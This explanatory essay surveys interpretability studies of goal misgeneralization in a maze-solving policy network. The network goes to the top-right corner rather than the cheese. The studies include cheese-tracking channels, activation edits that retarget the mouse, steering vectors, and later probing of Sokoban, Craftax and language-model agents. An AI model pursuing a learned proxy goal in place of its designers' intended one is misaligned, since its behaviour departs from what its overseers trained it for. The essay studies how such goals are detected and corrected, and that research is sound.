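Calling a mouse corner-seeking helps predict where it will go, but doesn't explain what in the network sends it there. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat goal misgeneralization as part of a wider problem of misaligned goals represented inside a network. They define a policy as planning towards such a goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to a favored set of outcomes. This is a much stronger condition than DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires no goal inside the network.

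Ngo and colleagues describe an agent with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts their reward. If the second model is wrong, improving the first will not fix it and can make the agent better at bringing about the wrong outcomes. The maze network is model-free, so it has no separate part that predicts the results of its moves. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks still plan towards internal goals.

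If a network does contain a goal, developers might be able to replace it. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a way to do this with very good interpretability tools, called "just retarget the search". Developers would find the network's own concept of what they want, such as the user's intentions, then find the search process the network uses to choose its actions and aim it at that concept. This would solve inner alignment directly, although developers would still have to pick the right target. The plan assumes that the network has concepts similar to human ones and runs a general search that can be aimed at different targets.

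Commenters returned to the old dispute about internal search. One thought that the systems people care about probably won't run a retargetable search, because searching takes more computation than following heuristics. If a system can compare only ten plans, most of its skill lies in coming up with those ten, and a new standard for choosing among them may not help much. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. Those heuristics would be useless if someone changed the program's goal to keeping as many pawns as possible.

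Wentworth replied that some heuristics work for many goals. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. This is a reasonable answer for mazes, but it doesn't show that a trained network contains a general search.

### When the mouse has to choose

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. This network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region.

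The researchers began with the network's behavior in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the top-right corner or in the training region. Each of the remaining 5,239 mazes had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so its goal misgeneralization was much milder than that of the mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner.

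Someone who always predicted that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues raised this to 82.4% with a statistical model that used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when any of the three distances was shorter. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and prediction accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Dropping either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because they are strongly correlated and one can replace the other.

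Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) had already described much of this work in a forum post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In one example from the post, a mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

The apparent effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. A mouse that planned routes and compared their lengths would have no reason to use the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suspect that the effect is real but are less sure of it than of the effect of the number of steps.

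Turner and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. This fits shard theory, which inspired the project and holds that training gives an agent a collection of goals that different circumstances activate. But the statistics would also fit a single rule, such as "go up and right unless the cheese is close". Two goals also don't account for everything the mouse did, since in some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. They at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that this was a mistake.

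### Eleven channels that track the cheese

As the network processes a picture of the maze, it computes internal numbers called activations. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 of them, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the picture, so an activation near the top left of the grid mostly reflects the top left of the maze.

Peli Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found eleven such channels by eye.

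A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the eleven channels' activations into the network as it processed the first maze, and let it finish its computation. If the channels convey only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

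Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information.

A second measure gave a weaker result. For the cheese channels, the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes when the cheese location was random, and by 0.88% when it matched. For eleven other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference. The team would have expected a larger gap for the cheese channels if they carried only the cheese's location. However, an average over all squares can be small even when the probabilities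 change a lot at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

### Moving the target by hand

The team then tried retargeting, which means editing a trained network's internals, without retraining it, to change which goal it pursues. They chose a spot in the maze and set the single activation at the corresponding grid position in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

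The edit worked best for spots near the route from the mouse's starting square at the bottom left to the top-right corner. The mouse often ignored edits for spots far from that route, just as it often ignores distant cheese. One of the researchers guessed, without running the statistics, that in the largest mazes edits to about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

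To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited network favored the direct path to each square. If the path has n steps and the network gives the correct moves probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root stops long paths from scoring low just because they are long. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores reflect the probability of a correct move at each step, not how often the mouse completes the path. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% at 0.695. It could reach the end more often by correcting its mistakes.

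Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

All eleven channels track the cheese, which is what the designers wanted the mouse to pursue. The team had found part of the machinery behind the mouse's correct behavior, but no representation of the corner, the proxy goal. The cheese channels don't explain why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

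### Adding and subtracting goals

Another edit bears more directly on whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

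At the starting square, subtracting the vector has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, because it leaves the activations for a maze without cheese. But the team computed the vector only once, with the mouse at the start. They then used it wherever the mouse went, with no guarantee that it would work away from the start.

Turner then made a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze had a path all the way to the corner of the picture, so Turner compared activations for the same maze with and without such a path. Adding the difference, called the top-right vector, made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. A top-right vector computed in one maze often worked in others. Turner could also add the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector and get both effects.

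The reverse operations failed in tests on 100 mazes. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it seek the corner less. Turner wrote that he did not know why the subtraction failed.

The two edits that might have corrected the mouse's goal misgeneralization failed, and the two that worked make its mistake more common. This isn't true of every network, though. Turner shows another from the same series in which adding the cheese vector did draw the mouse toward the cheese.

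Turner also tried the cheese vector on the network trained with the cheese always in the corner. The vector had no cheese-seeking to suppress, because that mouse never goes out of its way for cheese. The internal evidence about cheese-seeking therefore comes from networks that had learned to respond to the cheese to some degree, and not from this network, which is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization.

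### Changing what the mouse wants or what it sees

Turner and colleagues described the cheese channels as part of the network's motivation. A commenter asked why the channels didn't instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told their lunch is in another room will go there, but their desire for lunch hasn't changed. Editing channel 55 could likewise redirect the mouse by changing its belief about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

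The team replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally coincides with the cheese. On that view, changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation. They also argued that the channels do more than record a location, because different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze.

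The commenter accepted that motivation must be made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to predict what it will do with a false belief. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in learning how motivations are structured than in controlling advanced systems this way.

The evidence on the cheese vector mostly favors perception. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, while adding it signals that there is definitely cheese there. A mouse that already sees the cheese would gain nothing from the extra signal, which would explain why adding the vector fails. If Grietzer is right, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. In the examples Mini and colleagues examined, the vector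 worked only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector often produced the same behavior as removing the cheese, but in a few mazes it did not, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole effect.

The top-right vector might work in a similar way, by making the network respond as if there were a path to the corner. Subtracting it would then do nothing in a maze that has no such path. This account is more speculative, because adding the vector would also work if it instead raised the priority of the corner.

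The distinction matters for correcting the mouse because an edit to perception can send the mouse somewhere else without changing the process that weighs the cheese against the corner. Wentworth's proposal requires finding the process that uses the target. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels, and none of their edits shows that the network runs a search.

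### The channel that pushes the mouse up

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the same network closer to its output, where it turns information about the maze into a move. The researcher, a participant in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. The sum of its activations was large when the mouse had to go up, and this generally held in random mazes too.

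The researcher then collected decision squares where this sum was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, going up almost always led to it, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, but in 60% of all cases this took it toward the corner and away from the cheese. A second channel, number 73, showed nearly the same pattern for moving right.

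Channel 121 is closer to the source of the failure than the cheese channels are, but it favors a direction rather than representing the corner itself. That direction leads to the cheese in training mazes and often to the corner in others. The researcher proposed that many such components each push for a move, and that the final layers add up the pushes. On this account, the mouse goes to the corner when the pushes in that direction are stronger. Why the components respond to the path to the corner remains unexplained. The researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had disappeared.

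To check that the channel affects behavior, the researcher set all its activations to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% without the edit. The edited mouse succeeded where the original failed in 15.7% of the mazes, and the reverse happened in 3.5%.

The researcher chose these mazes because they favor the edit. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, and a push upward usually takes it toward the wrong corner. If the cheese were at the top left, the mouse would need to go up, and removing the push would probably make it do worse. The mazes were also fairly small, 15 by 15, because the mouse rarely found cheese at the bottom right of the largest ones. The experiment shows that the channel causes the mouse to go up, but zeroing it helps only in some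 mazes, and someone has to know where the cheese is to tell which ones.

### Goals and plans in later agents

Researchers have since found plans inside one model-free agent, but goals that they can edit remain harder to find. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict where the agent would later walk and push boxes. Editing the activations that the probes identified made the agent walk a longer route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%. The edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal of solving the puzzle. In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax,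 a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals no better from its activations than from the game state it observed, and edits based on the probes failed to redirect it. Bush had more success training copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferring the weights that changed most, 1% or less of the total, into the original. The original then pursued the new reward about as well as the copy did, but Bush concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that could be aimed at arbitrary ones. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. Their probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. But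 when they replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, its choice of moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once.
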